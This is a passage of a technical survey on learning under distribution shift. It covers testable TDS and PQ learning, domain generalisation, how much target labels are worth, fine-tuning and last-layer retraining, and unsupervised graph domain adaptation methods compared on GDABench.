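Withholding predictions is the one response to the two worlds that is safe in both. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, built a theory on it, known as TDS learning. A learner takes labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either accepts the target and returns a classifier or rejects the target altogether. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

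- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most a chosen tolerance ε.
- *Completeness*: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything.

The basic version assumes that some classifier in H labels both domains perfectly. In the library example, a learner with all four classifiers in H must reject, because accepting would break soundness in one of the worlds. A learner with only the two classifiers that treat both regions alike may accept, because its assumption rules out world 2, but the certificate is false if that assumption is false. The theory also covers the case where no classifier is perfect on both domains, but the guarantee then weakens to a constant multiple of λ plus ε. The same paper proves that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, and acceptance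 does not show how large λ is.

A learner can check a target without labels because the source labels already rule out most of H. Suppose the classifiers are straight lines through the centre of a plane, and the source labels fix the direction of the right line to within one degree either way. The remaining lines agree everywhere except in two thin wedges, which cover 4 of the 360 degrees, or about 1% of the source inputs if they are spread evenly in all directions. The learner counts how many target inputs fall in the wedges. It accepts the target if very few do, because all the remaining lines then give nearly the same answers on it, and rejects the target if, say, 30% do.

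Another test compares *moments*, which are averages of the features and of their products. If the source and target moments are close, the learner fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses its sign as the prediction. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same in both domains when their moments are close. The fit then carries over to the target if the true labelling rule lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the source.

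Neither test assumes anything about the target inputs, but both need an assumption about the source inputs, for instance that they follow a Gaussian distribution, and sometimes a great deal of computation. For convex sets in d dimensions, known algorithms for ordinary learning take time exponential in roughly √d, while any TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach from classification to predicting numbers with neural networks. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, if the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their spread. It also assumes a limit on how extreme the target *labels* can be, and they prove that some such limit is necessary. For more general networks the running time grows exponentially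 with the size of the first layer, so one could not yet run this check on a large image model.

Rejecting a whole target is also wasteful if most of it is familiar. In a related framework called PQ learning, the learner returns a classifier and a *selector* that decides which inputs the classifier answers. The selector may refuse only a small share of source inputs, but as much of the target as necessary. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this kind of abstention as what overcomes the hardness of arbitrary shift. In the library, the selector would accept the 30% of titles in region a and refuse the rest. The framework counts errors as a share of all target inputs, so the error rate among the answers can be higher. Errors on 5% of all titles would mean a 17% error rate among the answered titles.

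Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that if nothing is assumed about the source distribution, an efficient algorithm for refusing whole targets gives an efficient algorithm for refusing individual inputs, and vice versa, even though refusing whole targets seems a much blunter ability. A learner that rejects a target has detected some difference between the source and target inputs. Their method amplifies that difference until it has divided the inputs into regions where the learner accepts, regions with almost no source inputs, and regions with almost no target inputs. The resulting selector refuses only inputs in the regions with almost no source inputs.

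The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the source, certifying even linear classifiers is at least as hard as a long-standing problem in learning theory that researchers widely believe to be intractable. The same paper avoids this difficulty for linear classifiers, without using target labels, by letting the learner request labels for source inputs of its choice before it sees the target.

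Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made selectors much faster for several types of classifier. Their method repeatedly looks for a region that is much more common in the target than in the source, taking the classifier's own predictions into account, and refuses the inputs in it. If the selector may refuse a share η of the source, the error on the answered part of the target is at most

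λ_T + (λ_S + best source error) / η + ε

where λ_S and λ_T are the source and target parts of λ. Suppose λ_S and the best source error are both 1%. With η at 10%, the middle term is 20%, and with η at 20% it falls to 10%. A learner that refuses more can promise more.

The filtering paper also addresses a weakness in the original definition of completeness, which requires acceptance only when source and target inputs have identical distributions. Real domains never do, so a learner could satisfy the definition and still reject every real target. A *tolerant* learner must also accept when the distributions are close, and the filtering method meets this requirement.

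Another weakness appears when there is no shift. According to Stavropoulos, a standard TDS guarantee bounds the target error by λ plus the best source error plus ε. With no shift, λ is twice the best error, so the guarantee is three times the best error, or 15% for a problem where 5% is achievable. Stavropoulos improves this bound with a condition called *shift multiaccuracy*. For every classifier f in H, the fraction of the target on which the learner's classifier h disagrees with f must be at most f's source error plus ε. Checking this requires only source labels and target inputs. Applied to the best joint classifier h*, the condition limits the target error of h to λ + ε, or about 10% in the example.

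### Many source domains in place of the target

A learner with no target data can't measure a distance or run any of these tests. One alternative is to treat the domains themselves as a sample. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) assume that each domain is drawn independently from a distribution over domains, and that examples are then drawn from within it. In blood cell classification, for example, each patient is a domain.

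With N source domains and n labelled examples from each, they show that the average training loss differs from the expected loss on a new domain by an amount that shrinks roughly like

√(log N / n) + 1/√N

Only the first part depends on the number of examples per domain. The second is 0.32 for 10 domains, 0.1 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem. Labelling another million cells from the same ten patients does not reduce the second part.

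The guarantee applies to the average error over new domains. Suppose nine out of ten libraries file ledger papers under databases, and 70% of each library's titles contain the word "ledger". A classifier that follows the majority has an average error of 7%, with no errors in nine libraries and 70% error in the tenth.

The method also uses some target data, because its predictor takes in the unlabelled sample from the new domain along with the input to classify. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore places it between adaptation and generalisation. Blanchard and colleagues prove that such a predictor can be optimal for every domain if the distribution of inputs determines the labelling rule. The two worlds break that condition because they have the same input distribution but different labelling rules. A single classifier trained on the pooled data is a special case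 that ignores the new sample, so it can be used when no such sample is available.

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) seek a classifier whose error is below a threshold τ on all but a share γ of new domains, not just low on average. They assume that the hypothesis class H contains a classifier whose error is below τ by some margin α on every domain, and they choose the classifier whose worst error on the source domains is lowest.

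The number of domains needed depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest group of domains such that, for any subset, some classifier in H does well on that subset and badly on the rest of the group. The dimension is at most proportional to d · log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible H is. So anything learnable from one domain in the ordinary sense is also learnable across domains, given enough of them. The domain shattering dimension can be far smaller than this bound if the domains resemble each other.

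It is usually hard to get enough source domains. With three citation networks, using one as the target leaves only two sources. Even checking a finished model takes many domains. A model that fails on 10% of all domains has about a 5% chance of passing on 29 randomly drawn ones, so passing on five is weak evidence that it generalises. The domains must also be drawn from the same population as the eventual target. Twenty hospitals in one country are not a random sample of the world's hospitals, and the theorems don't apply to a hospital outside the population sampled.

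### An assumed invariant relation

The other substitute for target data is an assumption that some relation between inputs and labels is the same in every domain, including unseen ones. Formally, there is a representation Φ(x) of the input for which P(y | Φ(x)) is the same in every domain. For example, a query language in the title might indicate a database paper in any archive, while a certain style of punctuation might do so in only one. A classifier that uses only whether the title names a query language will then be as accurate in a new archive as in the old ones on titles that name one, and likewise on titles that don't, though its overall accuracy can change with the mix of titles. If a new archive produces values of Φ that no source contained, the classifier is back in region b.

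A method needs very few domains if the invariant relation is already known, but many more to discover it from data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a training method for discovering the relation. The paper gives a guarantee for linear representations, but the number of source domains this requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. Two domains were often enough in the paper's experiments. The paper gives no guarantee for nonlinear representations, which include neural networks.

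*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation can miss the natural invariance even in very simple problems that closely resemble those that motivated it. It can also do worse than ERM on new domains.

It is also hard to tell from the source domains whether a nonlinear predictor has found the invariant relation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) considers a predictor that matches the best invariant one on all but a share p of the observations. Only that remainder can make its error rate vary between domains, so the variance of the error rate is at most p²/4. If p is 1%, the bound is 0.000025, and a variance that small would pass almost any check for invariance. Yet the predictor may do anything on that 1%, and a new domain could consist mostly of similar inputs.

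## When some target labels are available

Someone who reads ledger papers can tell the two worlds of the ledger library apart. If all those papers belong to one class, a single label is enough. Real classes overlap, so it usually takes more than one label, but a few dozen can help a great deal.

### What a few labels reveal

With some target labels, we can check whether the labelling rule has changed. In the earlier example of concept shift, database papers make up 80% of source titles with the word "query" but only 40% of such titles in the target. Among 30 randomly drawn target titles with the word, we would expect about 24 database papers if the rule had not changed and about 12 if it had. Chance typically moves these counts by two or three papers, so 30 labels would almost always be enough to distinguish the two cases.

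A lower share does not prove that the library has changed how it files papers. In the label-shift example, the share fell to 31% only because database papers had become rarer. Target labels also help distinguish the two kinds of shift, because they show how often "query" appears in each class. In the label-shift example, 20% of the "other" titles contain "query", the same as in the source, compared with 43% in the concept-shift example.

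Labels also let a model learn a new class. Without them, it can at most mark robotics papers as "unknown". With some labelled robotics papers, one can add an output for robotics to the last layer and train it. Finding these papers by random sampling is slow, since a topic that makes up 3% of the target data supplies only about three of every 100 labels. One can search for more, but the papers found this way are not a random sample and shouldn't be used to estimate accuracy.

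### How many source labels a target label is worth

The value of a target label depends on where the source examples lie. Suppose the correct rule is a cut-off on a line. Target inputs are spread evenly, while the density of source inputs falls steadily to zero at the cut-off. Misplacing the cut-off by a distance t then causes a target error proportional to t, but a source error proportional to t². With 10,000 noise-free source labels, ERM can reach a source error of about 1/10,000, which places the cut-off to within about 1/100. About 100 target labels would give the same accuracy.

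Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, generalise this. Let E_S(h) and E_T(h) be the *excess errors* of a classifier h, meaning how far its source and target error rates exceed the best achievable in H. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

C · E_S(h) ≥ E_T(h)^ρ

for every h in H. In the cut-off example ρ is 2. If both domains have equally noisy labels, n source labels are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target labels. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives the best possible target excess error as proportional to

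(n_S^(1/ρ) + n_T)^(−1/(2−β))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target labels, and β runs from 0 for very noisy problems to 1 for noise-free ones. Ignoring constants, this is what 10,000 source labels are worth:

| ρ | Equivalent number of target labels | Extra source labels needed to match one more target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 201 |
| 4 | 10 | 4,641 |

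The exponent depends on which domain is the source, and it would be 1/2 if the two domains in the cut-off example swapped roles. When the exponent is below 1, source labels are more useful than target labels. This can happen when the source has more examples near the cut-off.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that training on only the more informative sample is optimal up to a constant factor. Because it is hard to know which sample that is, they consider all the classifiers whose error on the target sample is close to the lowest possible, and choose the one with the lowest source error. This method achieves the best rate, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't require knowing ρ.

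These results assume that the same classifier is best in both domains. Otherwise, learning from the source alone leaves extra error that more source data cannot remove. In the concept-shift library, the old rule is right for 60% of target papers, however many source papers it was learned from, while filing everything under "other" is right for 70%.

The number of target labels needed also depends on how much the target distribution differs from the source. In *When few labeled target data suffice*, Ha and Chen (2025) study linear models in which the label generates the features. For three kinds of shift, they prove that the number of target labels required grows with the dimension of the change rather than with the number of features. If a shift affects five directions among 1,000 features, most of the model can be estimated from source data and unlabelled target data, and target labels are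 needed only to correct those five directions.

### Using the labels only to test

The simplest use of target labels is to measure the existing model's accuracy. This makes sense when there are very few labels, the model may already be good enough, or nobody can change it. The labelled examples must be a random sample of the target data and must not be used for training or tuning.

Training on some of the target labels can help even when only a few dozen are available. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on survey data from one US state and applied them to another, for 7,650 pairings of state and task. A language model with 7 billion parameters turned each person's record into a list of numbers, and a small network made predictions from it. For predicting public health insurance coverage, fine-tuning the small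 network on 32 target labels improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 hardest pairings. With 64 labels, training on 32 and using the other 32 to choose settings beat using all 64 to choose settings on two of the three tasks.

### Retraining the last layer

Most of a neural network computes features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. *Linear probing* keeps the features and fits a new last layer. It suits a target where the features are still useful but should be weighted differently.

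Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, water or land. ERM reached 98.1% accuracy on average, but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had still learned to recognise the birds, since a model trained on such data scored 93.7% on its worst group when the birds appeared on plain grey. Fitting a new last layer on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common raised accuracy on the worst combination to 92.9%.

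Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell to 94.2%. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy also rose, from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. A new last layer can therefore make the model less accurate on the source, which matters if it still has to work there.

Updating only a small part of a network fails if the network does not already compute the features needed for the target task. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) adapts networks that approximate solutions to physical equations to new geometries. With 1,000 training examples, updating only the last layer and the normalisation settings (0.05% of the weights) was no better than training a new network from scratch. Fine-tuning the whole network worked best.

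### Fine-tuning the whole network

*Full fine-tuning* continues training every weight on the target labels, which can repair the features or damage them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared it with linear probing on ten image benchmarks. They trained each model on labels from one distribution, then tested it on that distribution and a shifted one. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the training distribution and 59% on the shifted one, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%.

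A small example shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the last layer multiplies the feature by a weight v. In every labelled example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing finds v = 2, which gives the correct output for all inputs. Full fine-tuning starting from v = 0 changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁, but the weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in the training data. In the limit of very small training steps, the result is v ≈ 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits every labelled example but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

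If training starts from v = 2 instead, there is no error left to correct, so the feature stays intact. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first, then full fine-tuning. On their benchmarks, the combination beat full fine-tuning alone by 1 point on data from the same distribution as the labels and by 10 points on shifted data.

In domain adaptation, the labels come from the target. If they cover the target well, the 2-point advantage of full fine-tuning is the more relevant result. The 7-point loss is more relevant if they cover only part of it, for example if all the labelled DBLP papers come from a single conference.

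It is also possible to fine-tune only some layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, did this with a pretrained image model on tissue scans from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite photographs from different regions and years (FMoW). The table gives target accuracy in per cent:

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
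| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last only | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the hospital shift mainly to lighting, which the first layer can correct. In the satellite images, the shape and spacing of buildings change, which affects later features. Fine-tuning only the right layers can therefore work better than fine-tuning the whole network, but comparing several choices of layers requires target labels.

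A recent medical study shows how hard the choice can be. In *AutoAdapt*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained 37.7-million-parameter model of bedside monitor signals to new hospital data. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

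| Labelled target patients | New last layer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, half of them with the event | 0.548 | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| A small group, with the event in only 1 to 6 | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.560 |

The rows cover different hospitals and tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. With 64 patients, training a new last layer was barely better than guessing, perhaps because the tasks differed from those the model had learned. This result contradicts the rule of thumb that one should train few weights when labels are few. With one to six positive patients, the three methods were nearly tied. Wang and colleagues' own method, which combines several adapted models, scored 0.877 in this second setting. They also used the dataset for development, however, so the simpler methods are a better guide to what to expect.

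### Training on both domains together

If the source data is still usable, a model can learn from both sets of labels by minimising

α · (average target loss) + (1 − α) · (average source loss)

The weight α controls how much the target data count. Pooling 9,360 ACM papers with 50 labelled DBLP papers gives DBLP 0.5% of the total weight. Setting α to one half makes each DBLP paper count as much as 187 ACM papers, so a few mistakes in the DBLP labels could have a large effect. Ha and Chen describe this as a trade-off between bias from the source and variance from the small target sample.

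Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on images whose original textures had been removed, with and without ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the altered images alone, and to 74.5% when the two kinds were simply pooled. Pooling also raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.8% to 40.7%. This supports keeping the source data, but the altered set had 1.2 million images, so the result does not help in choosing α for 50 labels.

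Joint training is most attractive when the labelling rule is largely unchanged and there are too few target labels to cover every class. After a concept shift, some source labels are wrong for the target, so it is better to reduce their weight or leave them out.

### Spending 100 labels

Suppose a librarian can label 100 randomly chosen DBLP papers, and the model's accuracy on the papers set aside for testing is 80%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

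0.8 ± 1.96 · √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

where n is the number of test papers. DBLP's smallest topic has 6% of its papers, which limits how many training examples it can supply:

| Test papers | 95% interval for accuracy | Training papers | Expected from the smallest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% to 88% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 69% to 91% | 50 | 3 |
| 25 | 64% to 96% | 75 | 4 or 5 |

None of these splits can detect a small improvement. Going from 80% to 85% on 50 test papers means getting two or three more right, which could easily be luck.

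A reasonable plan is to label 50 of the 100 papers first and test the existing model on them. If it does well enough, the other 50 can narrow the interval around its estimated performance. If it doesn't, the first 50 become training data, and the other 50 are reserved for testing the adapted model once it is finished. With only three papers from the smallest topic to learn from, joint training or a strongly regularised last layer is a safer start than full fine-tuning.

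*Cross-validation* makes fuller use of the labels. The 100 papers are split into five groups of 20, and each group in turn serves as the test set for a model trained on the other four. The final model trains on all 100. Cross-validation works well for one method chosen in advance, but if someone tries ten methods and reports the best score, that score will probably be too high. Wang and colleagues found that picking the method with the highest cross-validation score could be worse than using a fixed one.

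### Two meanings of "semi-supervised" in graph research

In graph research, "semi-supervised domain adaptation" can refer to two different problems:

| Usage | Source labels | Target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' formal definition | Plenty | A few |
| Qiao and colleagues | A few | None |

Under this report's definitions, Qiao and colleagues address unsupervised adaptation with an incompletely labelled source. Their method, SGDA, trains on the labelled source nodes and on its own predictions for unlabelled nodes in both networks. Someone with 50 labelled DBLP papers would have to change the training objective to use them.

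Wu and colleagues' survey is also inconsistent. Its overview of semi-supervised methods mentions labelled source data and unlabelled data from both domains, but no target labels. It also lists progressive graph learning in this category, although it describes the method without mentioning target labels.

Published scores for domain adaptation with some target labels are not comparable with scores for adaptation without them. A paper addresses the first problem if any term in its training loss uses the true label of a target node, and the second if none does.

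## When unlabelled target data is available and the classes are the same

Most methods for unsupervised domain adaptation with unchanged classes use one or more of four mechanisms: weighting the source examples, making source and target features similar, training on the model's own target predictions, and learning features from the target inputs. Each relies on an assumption in place of the missing target labels. If that assumption is false, the model can get worse on the target domain while its training loss falls, so other checks are useful.

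### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps ordinary training but makes source examples count more if inputs like them are common in the target:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

Under covariate shift, the expected value of this loss on the source equals the ordinary loss on the target, because multiplying by w turns each Pₛ(x) into Pₜ(x). Suppose 1,000 labelled source papers fall into two regions:

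| | Source papers | Share of target | Weight | Database papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region a | 900 | 30% | 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 | 80% |
| Region b | 100 | 70% | 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 | 20% |

If a model must give every paper the same label, "databases" is wrong for 26% of source papers and 62% of target papers, while "other" is wrong for 74% and 38%. ERM on the source data therefore gives "databases". The weighted loss reproduces the target error rates, so minimising it gives "other".

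A model that can fit each region separately would label a "databases" and b "other" with or without weights. Weighting therefore helps most when the model is too simple to fit both regions. It does little for a large neural network that fits every source label, because the loss is close to zero whatever the weights are.

Weighting also reduces the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². It is 200 here, so the 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 200 unweighted ones. If region b had only one source paper, that paper's weight would be 700 and the effective sample size would be about 2. If it had none, as in the ledger library, no weight could be calculated.

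In practice, the weights must be estimated from data. One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and turn its probabilities into ratios. Another is to use kernel mean matching to look for weights that make the weighted average of the source features equal the average of the target features. Liu and Ding describe SR-GNN, a graph method that applies kernel mean matching to representations that stay fixed during training.

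A very small effective sample size is a clear warning, and so is a domain classifier that is almost always right. These checks don't need target labels, but they can't detect a change in the labelling rule, and the weights can't correct one.

### Matching feature distributions

Another approach is to change the features until the two domains look alike. The network consists of a feature extractor g and a classifier f, and training minimises

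L = L_cls + α · L_align

L_cls is the classification loss on source labels, L_align measures the difference between source and target features, and α sets the balance between them.

A common choice for L_align is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a kernel k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / b), which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(s, t)

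Here s and s′ are source features, and t and t′ are target features. If all the source features are at one point and all the target features are at another, far away, the result is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the two points coincide, it is 0. A very small kernel width b makes all pairs look distant, and a very large one makes them all look alike. *Graph Domain Adaptation Does Not End with Representation Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds up five kernels of different widths and compares up to 1,000 nodes from each graph at a time.

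The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces this formula with a second classifier, the *domain discriminator*, which learns to tell source features from target features. One training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor processes a batch of source and target inputs.
2. The classifier predicts a label for each source input, and the discriminator predicts the domain of every input.
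3. The classifier and the discriminator each adjust their own weights to reduce their errors.
4. The feature extractor adjusts its weights to reduce the classifier's error and *increase* the discriminator's.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the discriminator makes this possible in a single backward pass. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α in the backward pass. If L_dom is the discriminator's loss, training minimises L_cls − α · L_dom over f and g and maximises it over the discriminator.

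Both versions assume that inputs with the same features have the same labels in both domains. Suppose the source and target features each form two equal clusters, "databases" and "other". The extractor could map the target's "databases" cluster onto the source's "other" cluster, and the target's "other" cluster onto the source's "databases" cluster. The MMD would be zero and the discriminator would do no better than chance, but every target prediction would be wrong. Even a perfect match between the feature distributions is harmful when the class proportions differ between the domains.

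A low alignment loss does not show that adaptation has worked. One check that needs no target labels is to train the model several times from different random starting points. If the runs reach similar alignment losses but predict different labels for many target examples, some of those predictions must be wrong. Alignment can also remove useful information. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sparse Causal Discovery with Generative Intervention for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* that aligning whole distributions of graphs can discard rare substructures, such as the part of a molecule that makes it toxic.

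Feature matching has nevertheless produced large gains on images. A standard test is Office-Home, which *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes as 15,588 images in 65 classes, with 12 adaptation tasks. In the results of *SPA++* (2025), a network without adaptation averages 46.1% accuracy and DANN averages 57.6%. CDAN, whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions, averages 65.8%, and several later methods exceed 70%. *PAS* (2026) points out that no method has consistently outperformed the others on all benchmarks. Gains were much less reliable on WILDS 2.0, a benchmark of shifts from practical applications.

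### Self-training on pseudo-labels

In self-training, a model trained on the source predicts labels for the target, and the most confident predictions become *pseudo-labels* for further training. The loss is

L = L_src + γ · (1/|C|) Σ −log p(ŷ | x)

where L_src is the source loss, C is the set of target inputs whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold, ŷ is the predicted class and γ is a weight. The model then makes new predictions, and the process repeats.

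Training a model on its own confident predictions can extend its knowledge step by step. Suppose the model is confident that papers with "query" in the title belong to databases, and some of those titles also contain "ledger". Training on these papers links "ledger" to databases, so the model can label papers whose titles contain only "ledger". This assumes that confident predictions are mostly right and that nearby inputs have the same label. If papers with only "ledger" in the title belong to another class, the model learns to mislabel them.

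If 600 pseudo-labels are 90% accurate, the model trains on 60 wrong answers and becomes more confident in them, so raising the confidence threshold in the next round may not remove them. Confidence rises whether or not self-training is working, which makes it a poor measure of accuracy. A class whose share of the predictions shrinks from round to round is a better warning sign.

A fixed threshold can cause this by excluding difficult classes. Luo and colleagues instead set each class's threshold at 0.95 times the highest confidence in that class. If the most confident "databases" prediction is 0.99, the threshold for databases is 0.94. If the most confident "security" prediction is only 0.70, the threshold for security is 0.665, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.95 would exclude every paper predicted to be about security. However, the lower thresholds mean that the model trains on less certain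 labels.

A related loss, *information maximisation*, uses every target prediction without choosing pseudo-labels. Liu and colleagues include it in GDABench, the benchmark that also supplied the graph statistics earlier:

L_IM = mean H(pᵢ) − H(mean p)

H is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of its prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The first term rewards certainty about each node, and the second rewards variety in the predictions across the graph. Assigning every paper to the same topic with certainty gives a loss of 0, while splitting the papers evenly among five topics with certainty gives −ln 5, or −1.61. The second term therefore discourages the model from collapsing to one class, but it also favours equal class sizes, and the largest topic in ACM is more than three times the size of the smallest.

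### Self-supervised pretraining on target inputs

Unlabelled inputs can also provide their own training task. In *contrastive learning*, for example, the network receives two copies of each paper with different words masked and learns to give them similar representations. For paper i, with representations zᵢ and zᵢ′ of its two copies, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

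where sim measures similarity, the sum runs over the other representations in the batch, including zᵢ′, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. After pretraining on inputs from both domains, a classifier learns from the source labels using the resulting features.

For this to work, the network has to group papers by something related to their topic, and the groups have to include papers from both domains. Otherwise the source labels give no information about the target groups. If almost all of a DBLP paper's nearest neighbours in feature space are other DBLP papers, the network may have learned to recognise the archive. A classifier can still work when the domains are separate, provided their classes are arranged in the same way. A falling pretraining loss doesn't show whether the classifier will work, because the loss doesn't involve the labels.

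GDABench includes contrastive learning and a task that reconstructs the target graph's edges from its node representations. Both run alongside classifier training instead of before it.

### Why matching is not enough on graphs

In a GNN, a structure shift can reverse the meaning of a representation. Suppose half the papers are database papers with the feature 1, and the rest have the feature −1. A simplified GNN represents each paper only by the average feature of its neighbours.

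| | Same-class neighbours | Representation of database papers | Representation of other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Target | 20% | −0.6 | 0.6 |

In both networks, half the papers have a representation of 0.6 and half have −0.6. The distributions already match, yet a classifier trained on the source gets every target paper wrong. A model that ignored the edges and used each paper's own feature would classify them all correctly.

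StruRW, the method of *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (2023), makes source neighbourhoods resemble those in the target. It predicts labels for the target nodes, uses them to estimate how often each pair of classes is linked, and resamples the neighbours of source nodes to match. In the example, links within a class get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and links between classes get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A source database paper with eight database neighbours and two others is then treated as if it had two database neighbours and eight others. Its representation becomes −0.6, as in the target, so the classifier learns the right rule.

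The correction depends on the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. If 20% of them were wrong at random, the estimated share of same-class neighbours in the target would be 39% instead of the true 20%, and the method would correct only part of the shift. In the 2023 paper, the improvements were significant where the structure shift was obvious and slight where changes in node features dominated.

Pair-Align, from *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, weights the edges and also corrects for changes in class proportions. It multiplies the loss on each source node by the estimated share of that node's class in the target divided by its share in the source. If security papers made up 6% of the source and 12% of the target, each labelled security paper would count twice. The method must therefore estimate two sets of weights without target labels.

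### Unequal propagation

A2GNN is simpler. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Propagation for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*, separate a GNN layer into *propagation*, which averages over neighbours, and *transformation*, which multiplies by trainable weights. A2GNN uses no propagation on the source and several steps on the target:

- Source features: σ(XW)
- Target features: σ(ÂᵏXW)

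Here X contains the node features, Â is the adjacency matrix with self-links and the usual scaling for degree, k is the number of steps, and W contains the weights, which both domains share. An MMD or adversarial loss then aligns the features from the two domains.

The paper tested the idea by adapting a model from DBLP to ACM. The scores are *Macro-F1*, which calculates an F1 score for each class from the model's false alarms and missed cases, then averages these scores so that small classes count as much as large ones.

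| Propagation on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither network | 57.43 |
| DBLP (source) only | 55.68 |
| Both | 72.41 |
| ACM (target) only | 75.43 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from propagation on the target. A plausible reason is that training without neighbours teaches the model which title words belong to which topic. Averaging over neighbours then adds words to each short ACM title from linked papers, about 80% of which are on the same topic. Liu, Fang and colleagues instead explain the result with an upper bound on target error, which they show is tighter for their design. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, their bound includes a joint error that cannot be measured from unlabelled data.

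A2GNN needs each target node's neighbours to be mostly of the node's own class, or at least distinctive for that class. In the example with 20% same-class neighbours, it would learn that a feature of 1 means databases, then average the features of the target neighbours and get every paper wrong.

### What GDABench found

Liu and colleagues built GDABench because earlier papers had used different datasets, processing and splits. It compares 16 specialised methods on 74 source-target pairs across five groups of graphs. They tuned each method over a grid of settings and averaged the results of three runs.

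The benchmark also includes much simpler models. SimGDA combines an ordinary GNN, or one of six variants, with either MMD or DANN, giving 14 models. SimGDA+ adds information maximisation, contrastive learning or edge reconstruction on the target, giving 42 combinations. The table gives *Micro-F1*, which equals accuracy when each node has one label, and the averages come from the benchmark's individual results. UDAGCN combines two graph networks with adversarial alignment, and GRADE aligns the small subtrees around each node.

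| Method | Citation to ACM | Average, six citation tasks | Average, six airport tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDAGCN | 70.24 | 72.0 | 39.5 |
| GRADE | 69.16 | 70.3 | 54.2 |
| StruRW | 70.59 | 71.3 | 51.4 |
| Pair-Align | 58.06 | 61.8 | 44.7 |
| A2GNN | 76.15 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| SimGDA | 70.80 | 74.4 | 56.9 |
| SimGDA+ | 73.18 | 77.4 | 61.8 |

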